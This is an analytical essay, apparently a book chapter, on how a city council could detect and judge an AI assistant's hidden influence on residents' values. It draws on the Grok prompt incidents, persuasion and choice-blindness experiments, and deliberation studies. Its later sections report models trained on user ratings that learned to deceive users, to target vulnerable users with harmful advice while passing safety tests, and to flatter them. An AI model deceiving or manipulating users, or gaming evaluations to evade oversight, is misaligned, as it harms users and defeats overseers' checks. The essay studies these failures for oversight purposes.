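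Even if these rates are accurate, they could not explain the city's rise in agreement. If 1,000 residents each had one conversation a week for two years, about 79 of their 104,000 conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Those 79 conversations could not change 300 minds unless many of them affected more than one person. A slight lean could more easily change that many minds, and a classifier might rate every conversation containing it as "none".

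### Testing for a lean that no single conversation reveals

An investigator could not detect the secret instruction to give residents four arguments for safety and two for privacy from any one transcript, because an assistant that picked six arguments by tossing a coin for each would choose at least four for safety about 34% of the time. Over 200 conversations, however, that assistant's share of safety arguments would almost always be between 47% and 53%, compared with 67% under the secret instruction. An investigator can therefore find a lean by comparing many conversations, even if each looks harmless.

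A tester can separate an assistant's flattery from its lean by asking the same question from opposite sides. One message supports the cameras and asks whether the writer is right, and the other is identical except that it opposes them. People who don't know the purpose of the test then score how far each reply supports the writer, from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral. Suppose the supporter's reply scores 8 and the opponent's scores 6. The average is 7, two points above neutral, which suggests that the assistant flatters writers on both sides. Half the difference between the scores is 1, which measures its lean towards the cameras. A tester who sent only the first message would have put the lean at three points. The calculation assumes that flattery raises both scores equally.

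The tester should use many pairs of questions, because even a thousand answers to one question reveal little about how the assistant answers others. She should send them from accounts with different histories, such as a woman who lives alone and a shopkeeper, in case the assistant treats them differently. She should also test each language that residents use, and have native speakers check that the translated questions are equally forceful. All the tests should be repeated after each update. With 40 pairs, five user profiles and three languages, that makes 1,200 questions per version, which software can send in an afternoon.

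The *New York Times* compared versions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey organisation. They recreated its earlier behaviour by supplying the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

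By 11 July 2025, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Averaging all 41 questions would have hidden much of the change, so the council should report its results question by question. The reporters also tested a business version that runs without xAI's editorial prompts, and its answers were much more neutral. The prompts were the main difference between the versions, so they are the likely cause of the slant.

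Comparing versions can detect a change, but the original version may already lean to one side. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing models for ideological bias, used the prompt that xAI had deployed for Grok 4 as its neutral baseline, which is reasonable for detecting later changes but doesn't show that the prompt was neutral. A perfectly even score isn't always desirable either. If there is strong evidence that cameras reduce burglary, an honest assistant will support that claim more than its opposite. The council should test factual claims against the evidence and use the matched pairs only for questions about what matters more.

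### Evidence that someone intended it

A slant in a model's answers does not show whether anyone intended it. xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI attributed this to the model's own reasoning about who had built it, in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). An outsider who saw only the answers might have assumed that Musk had ordered the slant.

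The most direct evidence of intention is an instruction to the model. An investigator should look for goals as well as tactics, because the DeepMind experiment found that a model given only a hidden goal could be about as persuasive on policy as one instructed to manipulate. Shen and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment by Sahand Sabour and others. If the city's system prompt contains "help residents see the value of cameras", that line could matter more than any number of break-in stories.

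The effects of training objectives are harder to trace. If the supplier trains the assistant to earn high ratings from users, and residents like firm moral verdicts, training may produce more of them without anyone planning it. Sharma and colleagues tested this possibility with a preference model, a program used in training to score replies by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best. On these artificial prompts, choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of chosen replies that were disempowering, so the objective did not create or correct the problem.

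Internal experiments can show what a supplier knew or intended. Suppose it tested two versions of the assistant, found that one moved residents' opinions two points further towards safety, and released that one. If its report gives the shift as the reason for the release, the supplier intended the effect. If the report mentions the shift but gives speed as the reason, the supplier knew about the effect and accepted it. If nobody measured opinion, the experiment is not evidence of knowledge or intent, although the supplier may still have been careless. Change logs record who altered the system, when, and with whose approval, so an investigator can check whether the lean appeared before or after the alteration.

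### The Grok incident of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The term refers to an unfounded claim that white people there are the victims of an organised campaign of killing. Fortune (2025) reported that when a user asked how many times the television company HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then immediately began discussing South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and also got a reply about white genocide. She told reporters in a story carried by Newsday that it seemed "pretty clear that someone had hard-coded it".

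Her inference was a good one. If the same subject suddenly appears whatever people ask, the cause is unlikely to be the users' questions or a gradual drift in the training data. But the replies could not show whether someone had changed the prompt, retrained the model or added a filter. They also could not show who was responsible or whether that person had permission.

Grok's account of its own instructions could not substitute for system records. In its answers to users, Grok described instructions to accept the claim of "white genocide" as real and mention it even when answering unrelated questions. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* notes that Grok is an unreliable source because language models often make things up. Its account fitted the replies, but a model could produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without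 having seen any such instruction.

More than a day later, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change got around xAI's review process. Grok's outputs alone could not have identified the prompt as the cause or pointed to a deliberate act, as these details did.

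They still left a lot unexplained. xAI blamed a "rogue employee" but did not name the person, according to CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted 'white genocide' mentions*, so the public had only the company's word that the change was unauthorised. In February, an xAI cofounder had similarly blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change for blocking results that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*. Around the time of the May incident, Grok also questioned how many people were killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

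Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that someone had deleted many of Grok's replies within hours. An investigator in the city should therefore save the assistant's answers as soon as she suspects a problem. She should also expect any slant in them to be much harder to notice than Grok's. People spotted the Grok change because it showed up in answers to questions about television and dogs. An instruction to mention burglary only when residents ask about public order would not have stood out.

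After the incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on the software-sharing site GitHub, but the published history was incomplete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI partly blamed an instruction telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was missing from the published prompts, and recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

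The council can check for such gaps by sending identical questions to the assistant that residents use and to the same model running with the published prompt. If the answers differ by more than chance, something in the live system is missing from the published record, such as an extra instruction, a filter or a different version of the model.

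## Whether people keep a value once they learn where it came from

Suppose residents learn from the system records that the council secretly told the assistant to favour safety. Some of the 300 new supporters may feel cheated, while others may be glad the assistant changed their minds. On Frankfurt's account, the value is a person's own if they endorse it on reflection, while on Christman's it is their own if they would not have resisted the way they acquired it. The council can test for endorsement by changing what residents know, whom they talk to or how long they go without the assistant, and then asking them again which value they put first.

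| Test | Counts for a chosen value | Counts against | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the influence | Residents keep the value and accept how they came to it | They drop it, or keep it but resent the method | Anger at the council, or reasons people invent afterwards |
| The best opposing case | They can answer it, or they revise for a reason they can name | They give the value up without being able to say why | A skilled persuader can also shift well-founded views |
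| Deliberation with others | Support holds up after people hear both sides | Support falls back towards its old level | Group pressure or slanted briefing papers |
| Time without the assistant | They still apply the value to new cases | The value fades, or they can't apply it alone | People forget good reasons and keep bad habits |

### Telling people about the influence

The closest experiment to a disclosure test is about shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They did not know that the researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to count as sponsored.

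| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

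Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most participants noticed no bias. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, only 22.3% reported any, but they usually named the right books. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, though it still outperformed both methods that relied on placement alone. The warning and labels changed people's choices so little that the difference could be due to chance.

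Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the condition. The researchers next told them which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the three persuasion conditions, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that participants mostly stuck with their choices and that the chatbots had created genuine conviction.

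That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Most participants preferred the dollar even before they knew about the sponsorship, so a five-point fall means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up. Participants also couldn't swap their book for another, so someone who realised that she would have preferred a different title could only keep the promoted one, from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, or take a dollar. Her choice measured whether the book was worth more than a dollar to her, not whether she would have picked it without the chatbot. Many participants would not have, since 34 more people in every 100 chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot than with the neutral one.

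The council should therefore offer residents a real choice after disclosure, with privacy and "undecided" among the answers. It should also tell them specifically what the assistant did. In the book experiment, people who had already seen the warning and labels gave up their books as often after the full explanation as people who had seen neither, so they had probably not understood what the labels meant. The chatbot also persuaded people partly by neglecting the unsponsored books. Conversations in which it added caveats to those books, or described them flatly, were more likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored one. A resident who learns only that the council instructed the assistant still doesn't know what she missed. The council could tell her that the assistant gave her two of the six arguments for privacy, and show her the other four.

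Some residents may stop valuing safety only because they are angry with the council. To check for this, the council could give the same explanation to safety supporters who have never used the assistant. If they stop valuing safety just as often, the cause is probably anger at the council rather than the assistant's influence.

### Endorsement and rationalisation

A resident who keeps her view after disclosure may endorse it, or she may be finding reasons for it because she already thinks of it as hers. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have shown how easily people find such reasons in their studies of choice blindness, the failure to notice a mismatch between what one chose and what one got.

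Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements. When participants turned the first page over, a lightly glued slip of paper came off, reversing two statements but leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare now seemed to have said the opposite.

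The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. In all, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had originally said. People missed the reversal almost a third of the time even when they had given the strongest possible rating.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) used a similar trick during a Swedish election campaign. They altered 113 people's answers to policy questions so that the total favoured the coalition each person opposed. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted the false total as their own. Afterwards, 10% switched their voting intention to the other coalition, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided.

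Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* that people's views were still shifted towards the false answers a week later, and that the shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for those answers. So if the assistant asks residents to explain why they favour safety, explaining may strengthen that view.

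How often people miss a false answer depends on the method. *Depolarizing American voters* reports two American experiments in which participants corrected 12% and 41% of the false answers. Altering people's answers also does not always change their vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the election study in Argentina. Participants missed many of the altered answers, but none of the 56 people interviewed in person switched candidates. In an online version with about 3,100 people, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

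Confidence ratings may also help to tell endorsement from rationalisation. In the Argentine study, participants were less confident in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration. The council could look for residents who defend safety fluently but report low confidence in their answer. This sign needs more testing, because the online study moved altered answers close to the middle of the scale, and people may feel less sure of any answer there.

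These experiments don't show that people have no real values. Hall and colleagues point out that if we rejected every attitude vulnerable to the trick, we would have to say that half of Sweden had no views on its most visible moral controversies. Many of the city's 550 long-standing safety supporters would probably fall for it too. A resident's good defence of safety is weak evidence that they chose the value, but even an invented defence doesn't show that the assistant gave it to them.

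### Giving people the other side

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied whether a corrective conversation can undo AI persuasion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. When the AI argued for the theory, people found it more collaborative and thought its arguments were better.

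The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened and had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended about six points below where it had started. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

These results are encouraging, but the experiments combined disclosure with rebuttal, so they can't show which one worked. The researchers also measured the effect only immediately, not whether it lasted. Since belief ended below its starting point, the correction evidently persuaded people as well as cancelling the earlier conversation. An AI that can talk people out of a planted belief may also be able to talk them out of one they reached by themselves.

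The council could allow for this by having equally skilled speakers give strong arguments for privacy to some residents and weak ones to others, chosen at random. People who value safety for reasons should respond more to the strong arguments. If residents respond equally to both, they are probably reacting to the speaker's skill or to social pressure.

Rebutting false claims would not be enough in the city, because the assistant's arguments may all have been sound. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments, its claims averaged 86 out of 100 for accuracy, but it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. Fact-checking software had rated 91% of the theories false, so the researchers knew that lowering belief counted as a correction. Nobody knows whether moving people towards safety or towards privacy would be a correction, so the council should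 also give privacy supporters the best case for safety.

### Letting time pass

If residents stop using the assistant and the value fades, they may never have made it their own, although good influence fades as well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that human persuaders' effects had almost vanished after ten months. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested AI conversations in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in 2025. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about those events. One to two months later, belief in other conspiracy theories was lower in some analyses but not all.

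A value that lasts is not necessarily chosen either. Participants in Strandberg and colleagues' study still showed a shift, a week later, towards answers they had never given. The council would learn more by testing what residents can do without help. It could ask a random half of volunteers to stop using the assistant for three months, then give both halves an unfamiliar case, such as police drones over a park. Residents who have made the value their own should be able to say how it applies and where it stops, while those who have relied on the assistant may wait for an answer or repeat phrases about street cameras.

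### Deliberation as a yardstick

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling at Stanford in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. Organisers poll a random, representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the same poll again.

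If support for safety in the city stayed near 85% after such a deliberation, that would be some evidence that residents had chosen the value. A fall to 60% would suggest that many had held the view only because they hadn't heard the other side. The council should also poll a random comparison group that doesn't deliberate.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used past deliberative polls to judge the influence of AI in *DeliberationBench*. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either public policy or travel with one of six leading models, which were not instructed to persuade. The policy conversations covered 65 proposals from four earlier polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbot design. Across the proposals, opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The travel conversations showed no such relationship.

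The spread of opinion on American politics, however, changed in opposite directions. On a 0–10 scale, the standard deviation had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls, but it rose by 0.11 after conversations with AI. Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, but they did not test this.

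They describe their benchmark as procedural, but it compares changes in opinion without examining how people arrived at them. If deliberation and a frightening story about a break-in both raise support for cameras by seven points, the benchmark gives them the same result. It can also miss a constant shift in one direction. Suppose deliberation changes support for safety on three questions by −4, 0 and +4 points, and the assistant changes it by +1, +5 and +9. The correlation is perfect, although the assistant has pushed residents five points further towards safety on every question than deliberation did.

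Deliberative polls are not a neutral standard either, because somebody has to choose the briefing materials, and polls go out of date. An AI might also depart from a poll's result because it has better information. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's influence may work differently from deliberation, and they advise developers not to train models to match the polls. A supplier that did so could produce the same shifts in opinion as the polls by any method that worked.

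### When AI writes the agreement

AI can help people reach an agreement with their full knowledge and consent. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a five-step system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher.

1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion.
2. A language model drafts many statements of the group's common ground.
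3. Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how she would rank the drafts.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the drafts that the group sees.
5. The members vote and write criticisms, and the system produces revised drafts for another vote.

In research involving 5,734 participants, more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups also became less divided. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the system initially represented majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, then gave minorities extra weight after the round of criticism.

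This process is much more open than the council's secret instruction, because people know an AI is drafting the statement and can object to it. But the system selects each statement because it predicts that people will endorse it, so their endorsement is poor evidence of anything beyond the prediction being correct. "The city should balance safety and privacy" might beat every precise proposal because each resident can read their own view into it. The council could check by asking each resident separately what the statement implies for cameras, phone records and locker searches. If their answers are as divided as before, they have endorsed the same statement without agreeing on a value.

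*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports an objection by Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. In this procedure, a resident responds to a draft and doesn't have to answer a neighbour who disagrees with her. The system's designers also influence which agreement people reach, since a different voting rule can give more weight to minorities. Tessler and colleagues accept that the models' opacity could undermine the legitimacy of the results, and propose building explicit principles of fairness into the system and monitoring it.

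An agreement reached this way can still be chosen, and the case for saying so would be stronger if the council published the voting rule and the losing drafts, and let groups report that they disagree. *Habermolt* (2026) describes an existing alternative, Pol.is, which maps where people disagree instead of producing a single statement. The paper also proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because participants otherwise have to keep reading and writing as the discussion develops. That saves time, but a resident whose representative agrees to something has not yet endorsed it herself.

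### The tests in the city

The council could combine several of these tests by recruiting 1,600 of the new safety supporters and randomly dividing them into four groups of 400. One group would learn about the secret instruction, another would hear the missing arguments for privacy, a third would get both, and the last would get neither. All of them would then go three months without the assistant.

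Suppose 90% of people given neither disclosure nor the privacy arguments still put safety first, compared with 86% after disclosure alone, 70% after the arguments alone and 60% after both. The four-point effect of disclosure alone could be due to chance, but the 20-point effect of the arguments could not. For most of those who changed their minds, not having heard the privacy arguments mattered more than the secrecy about where their value came from.

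The council also gives both the disclosure and the arguments to long-standing safety supporters, and 80% of them keep the value, compared with 60% of new supporters. The new supporters' view is therefore less settled, though some of the gap may exist only because they have held it for less time. People who recently came to favour safety without using the assistant would be a better comparison, if the council could find enough of them. At these rates, 440 of the 550 long-standing supporters in every 1,000 residents would still favour safety, as would 180 of the 300 new ones. Support would be 62%, plus any privacy supporters persuaded by the case for safety.

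### If endorsement can be engineered

Those 180 residents have kept the value through every test in the experiment, and Frankfurt would probably say it is theirs. The council still has to consider whether the assistant could have prepared them to pass. It may have taught them answers to the usual objections and encouraged them to feel grateful for its guidance.

Suppose 90% of people who reasoned their way to valuing safety pass the tests, compared with 30% of people whom the assistant steered to that value. Passing then triples the odds that a resident reasoned her way there. If the assistant's preparation raises the pass rate among people it steered to 90%, passing doesn't change the odds. The residents' answers would look the same in both cases, so the council could not tell from them how informative the tests were.

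The council would have to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on what residents think of their own values, such as the assistant's instructions and comparisons with towns that don't use it. It could also check whether the tests can detect the assistant's influence. Volunteers who have consented to persuasion would talk for several months to one of two versions of the assistant, one favouring safety and the other privacy, and then take the same tests. If people won over by the two versions pass equally often, and as often as people who reached their views without the assistant, the council should stop treating a pass as evidence that residents chose the value.

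## When the overseers have been influenced too

Many of the tests so far compare residents with people the assistant has never reached, and all of them need someone to judge the results. In the hardest version of the city, every resident uses the assistant and so do the neighbouring towns, so no comparison group or independent judge is available. Officials use it to summarise transcripts, pollsters to draft their questions, and academics to condense the research on public opinion. When the council asks them whether residents came to put safety first by their own reasoning, they all say yes.

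### Why their approval is weak evidence

Honest overseers can still miss an assistant's bias. An official checking transcripts for unfairness to privacy can only compare them with the arguments for privacy that she knows. If the assistant gave her the same four arguments for safety and two for privacy as everyone else, a transcript with that mix will look balanced to her. She won't notice that four privacy arguments are missing, because she has never heard them. The check is circular because the council is using her judgement to assess the assistant that helped form it.

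Bayes' rule shows how much her approval should count. It multiplies the odds that the assistant steered residents by the ratio of the probability of the evidence if it did to the probability if it didn't. Suppose the council starts with a 50% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 1, and overseers would approve 95% of the time in either case. The ratio is 95/95, so the suspicion stays at 50% after they approve. It would also stay at 50% if they disapproved, because the ratio would be 5/5.

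Approval can even be evidence of steering. If overseers would approve 95% of the time in a steered city but only 60% in an unsteered one, where they would hear more criticism, their approval raises the probability of steering from 50% to 95/155, or about 61%.

Suppose the council recruits a separate panel of people who don't use the assistant. The panel raises an alarm in 90% of steered cases and 30% of others. An alarm triples the odds of steering, which raises the suspicion from 50% to 75%. If the panel raises no alarm, the odds are multiplied by 10/70 and the suspicion falls to 12.5%. The panel is useful despite its false alarms because its verdict depends on whether steering occurred.

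If a second panel with the same record also raises an alarm, the council can triple the odds again, raising the suspicion to 90%, only when the two panels make their mistakes independently. If the second panel always copies the first, the suspicion stays at 75%. If it copies half the time and judges for itself the other half, two alarms justify a suspicion of about 81%. The same caution applies to a transcript review, a poll and an expert report that all relied on the assistant.

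The council would have to keep checking the panel's 90% detection rate and 30% false-alarm rate, because panel members may start using the assistant. If they came to notice only 45% of steered cases and still raised false alarms in 30% of others, an alarm would raise the suspicion of steering only to 60%.

### When approval is the training signal

Developers face the same difficulty when they train a system on human approval. The system can score higher by giving better answers or by changing what people approve of. The second can happen without the system planning it, because training reinforces whatever earned a high score.

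Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model, a fixed reward function *R* scores each action an AI system takes in a given situation. Carroll and colleagues replace *R* with a family of functions *R*_θ, where θ stands for a person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same person may score the same action differently later.

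In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the theories at first and scores the first showing −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later showing +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the total after *H* showings is −100 + 100(*H* − 1), which is positive from the third showing onwards. A system that maximises Bob's total score over more than two steps will therefore convert him, and his later approval will be sincere.

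Bob's preferences change over time, so whether the system has served him well depends on which of them should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful. The table lists six of them.

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converting him pays off after a few steps |
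| Bob's at the end | Converting him pays off at once, because his earlier objections no longer count |
| Bob's at the start | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system works to keep him one |
| Those Bob would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help him to develop better ones |
| Those that someone has judged to be correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| Every possible Bob's, with the AI acting only if none of them would be better off without it | Doing nothing may be the only option |

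More data on Bob's ratings would not settle the question. Carroll and colleagues point out that another story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the AI is a piano teacher and Bob is a child who hates his first lessons but comes to love playing. The scores could be identical, yet many people would want the teacher to persist. Similarly, residents who now put safety first may approve of the assistant even though they would have objected to it earlier, and the council cannot tell from their ratings which view to trust.

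### What training on feedback has produced

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one task, users wanted to book tickets, but the booking tool failed. They disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users rewarded it for doing so.

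The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their backgrounds and to encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In the city, 2% would be 20 of every 1,000 residents, and officials outside that group would receive good advice and could honestly approve of the assistant.

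Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations.

All the conversations were simulated and lasted one or two exchanges, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The experiment shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but it does not show how often this happens in deployed systems or whether it changes people's values.

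Studies with human evaluators found a milder form of the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on human feedback raised evaluators' approval by 6.0% to 14.3%, depending on the task, but barely made the answers more correct. Evaluators also made more mistakes when judging the answers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users found an assistant less respectful and less satisfying when its instructions put accuracy before agreement. They preferred sycophantic versions that were much less accurate under pressure, although the researchers detected no difference in how often users changed their opinions.

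User approval also misled OpenAI about an update to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI released it because users had rated it favourably. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

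Some developers have since become warier of such ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger whose developers decided not to train it directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings. One reason was that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. But they still tested new versions by how much people used them over one week, which is too short to reveal a slow change in what users value.

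Users who have been seriously misled may be more satisfied than most. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations received more thumbs-up ratings than average when they contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. If a supplier trained the city's assistant on such ratings, it would reward the assistant for mistakes that residents had not noticed. Competition could add to the pressure to mislead. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated voters and found that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This kind of harmful behaviour emerged even when they told the models to be truthful.

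### Evidence in a city where everyone is exposed

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how people's preferences develop with an AI system to how they would have developed if it had done nothing. They concede that this baseline is hard to establish in practice. When everyone uses the assistant, the council has no comparison group in which to observe the baseline and has to reconstruct it from other evidence.

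A careless choice of baseline can hide a large change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, measured against a baseline that depends on the context. Suppose the council allows the assistant to shift support for safety by three points a year but resets the baseline annually to whatever residents believe. Support could rise by 30 points in ten years without the assistant ever exceeding the limit.

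**Records from before deployment.** The assistant can't have influenced the survey that found 55% support before it arrived, or old letters, council minutes and interviews. These records show that views have changed, but not why. Values also shift through cultural drift, between generations and after sudden changes in conditions, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out. Old surveys cover only the questions someone thought to ask. If officials have the assistant summarise the archive, its bias may affect their view of the past, so people should read at least a sample of the originals.

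A town with a different assistant can serve as a partial comparison, but the two products may run on the same model. If the city's assistant raised support for safety by ten points and the town's raised it by eight, the comparison would show an effect of only two points. A place where few people use AI would be a better comparison. It is likely to differ from the city in other ways, such as wealth, crime or trust in the police, so the council should compare how views changed in each place and not just where they ended up.

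**Late adopters.** Everyone may use the assistant now, but some people began two years ago and others last month. Suppose 85% of early users put safety first, compared with 70% of late adopters. Longer exposure could explain the gap, but so could distrust of the council that made people slow to sign up. If the council follows both groups for another year, and late adopters move towards 85% while early users stay where they are, exposure becomes a more likely explanation. This comparison will only be possible for a few years, because after that the new users will all be children and people moving into the city.

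The council could temporarily switch the assistant off in randomly chosen districts, or remove the suspected lean from its answers there. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to intervene instead of just watching. It models a person who chooses repeatedly between options, and an observer who sees only the choices. Suppose the person mistakes a fifth of her failures for successes. An option that works 50% of the time will seem to work 60% of the time, because she also counts a fifth of the other 50% as successes. She will then behave exactly like an unbiased person for whom the option works 60% of the time, so the odds that she is biased stay the same however long the observer watches.

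Intervening can help reveal a bias that depends on what the person already believes. Biechy and colleagues show that if an observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will probably abandon it, while someone who explains away unwelcome evidence will probably keep choosing it. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on belief. Their theory concerns biased users, not values that people absorbed from an AI system, so it supports the withdrawal test only by analogy.

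As with an update that removes the lean, the council would learn more from a fall in support for safety than from no change. But some residents might change their answers because they are annoyed at losing a useful service, which is a reason to edit the assistant's answers rather than shut the service down.

The system's own records, such as saved instructions, training objectives and old versions of the model, don't change when officials' opinions do. An investigator can ask the first version and the current one the same questions and compare their answers, even if her own beliefs about safety have changed. But the supplier controls these records and may not have kept them. Sharma and colleagues had to study trends in conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. They also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow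 one person's views from month to month.

As in the Grok incident, the model's explanations can't replace these records. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. The records don't show whether anyone's mind changed, so the council also needs evidence about residents, such as a change in late adopters' views. These two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so if they agree, they deserve more weight than several reports that officials wrote with the assistant's help.

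### Overseers before AI

Judges, journalists and officials have always absorbed the values of the society they oversee. An inspector who had grown up in the isolated village with one church and one schoolteacher would probably have found nothing wrong with the villagers' agreement. If sharing a society's influences makes an overseer's approval worthless, it seems nobody has ever been fit to judge a consensus.

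Much of this objection is right. In the past, overseers' approval was often weaker evidence than people supposed, but it usually had some value because overseers had different influences. Suppose that, before the assistant, officials would have approved 90% of unsteered agreements but only 60% of steered ones, because some officials read other newspapers or had lived elsewhere. Their approval would have reduced a 50% suspicion of steering to 40%. Even this modest effect may disappear when everyone relies on one assistant. Developers can also adjust an assistant, unlike a scripture, to whatever its overseers approve of, and the lock-in theorem relies on this kind of feedback.

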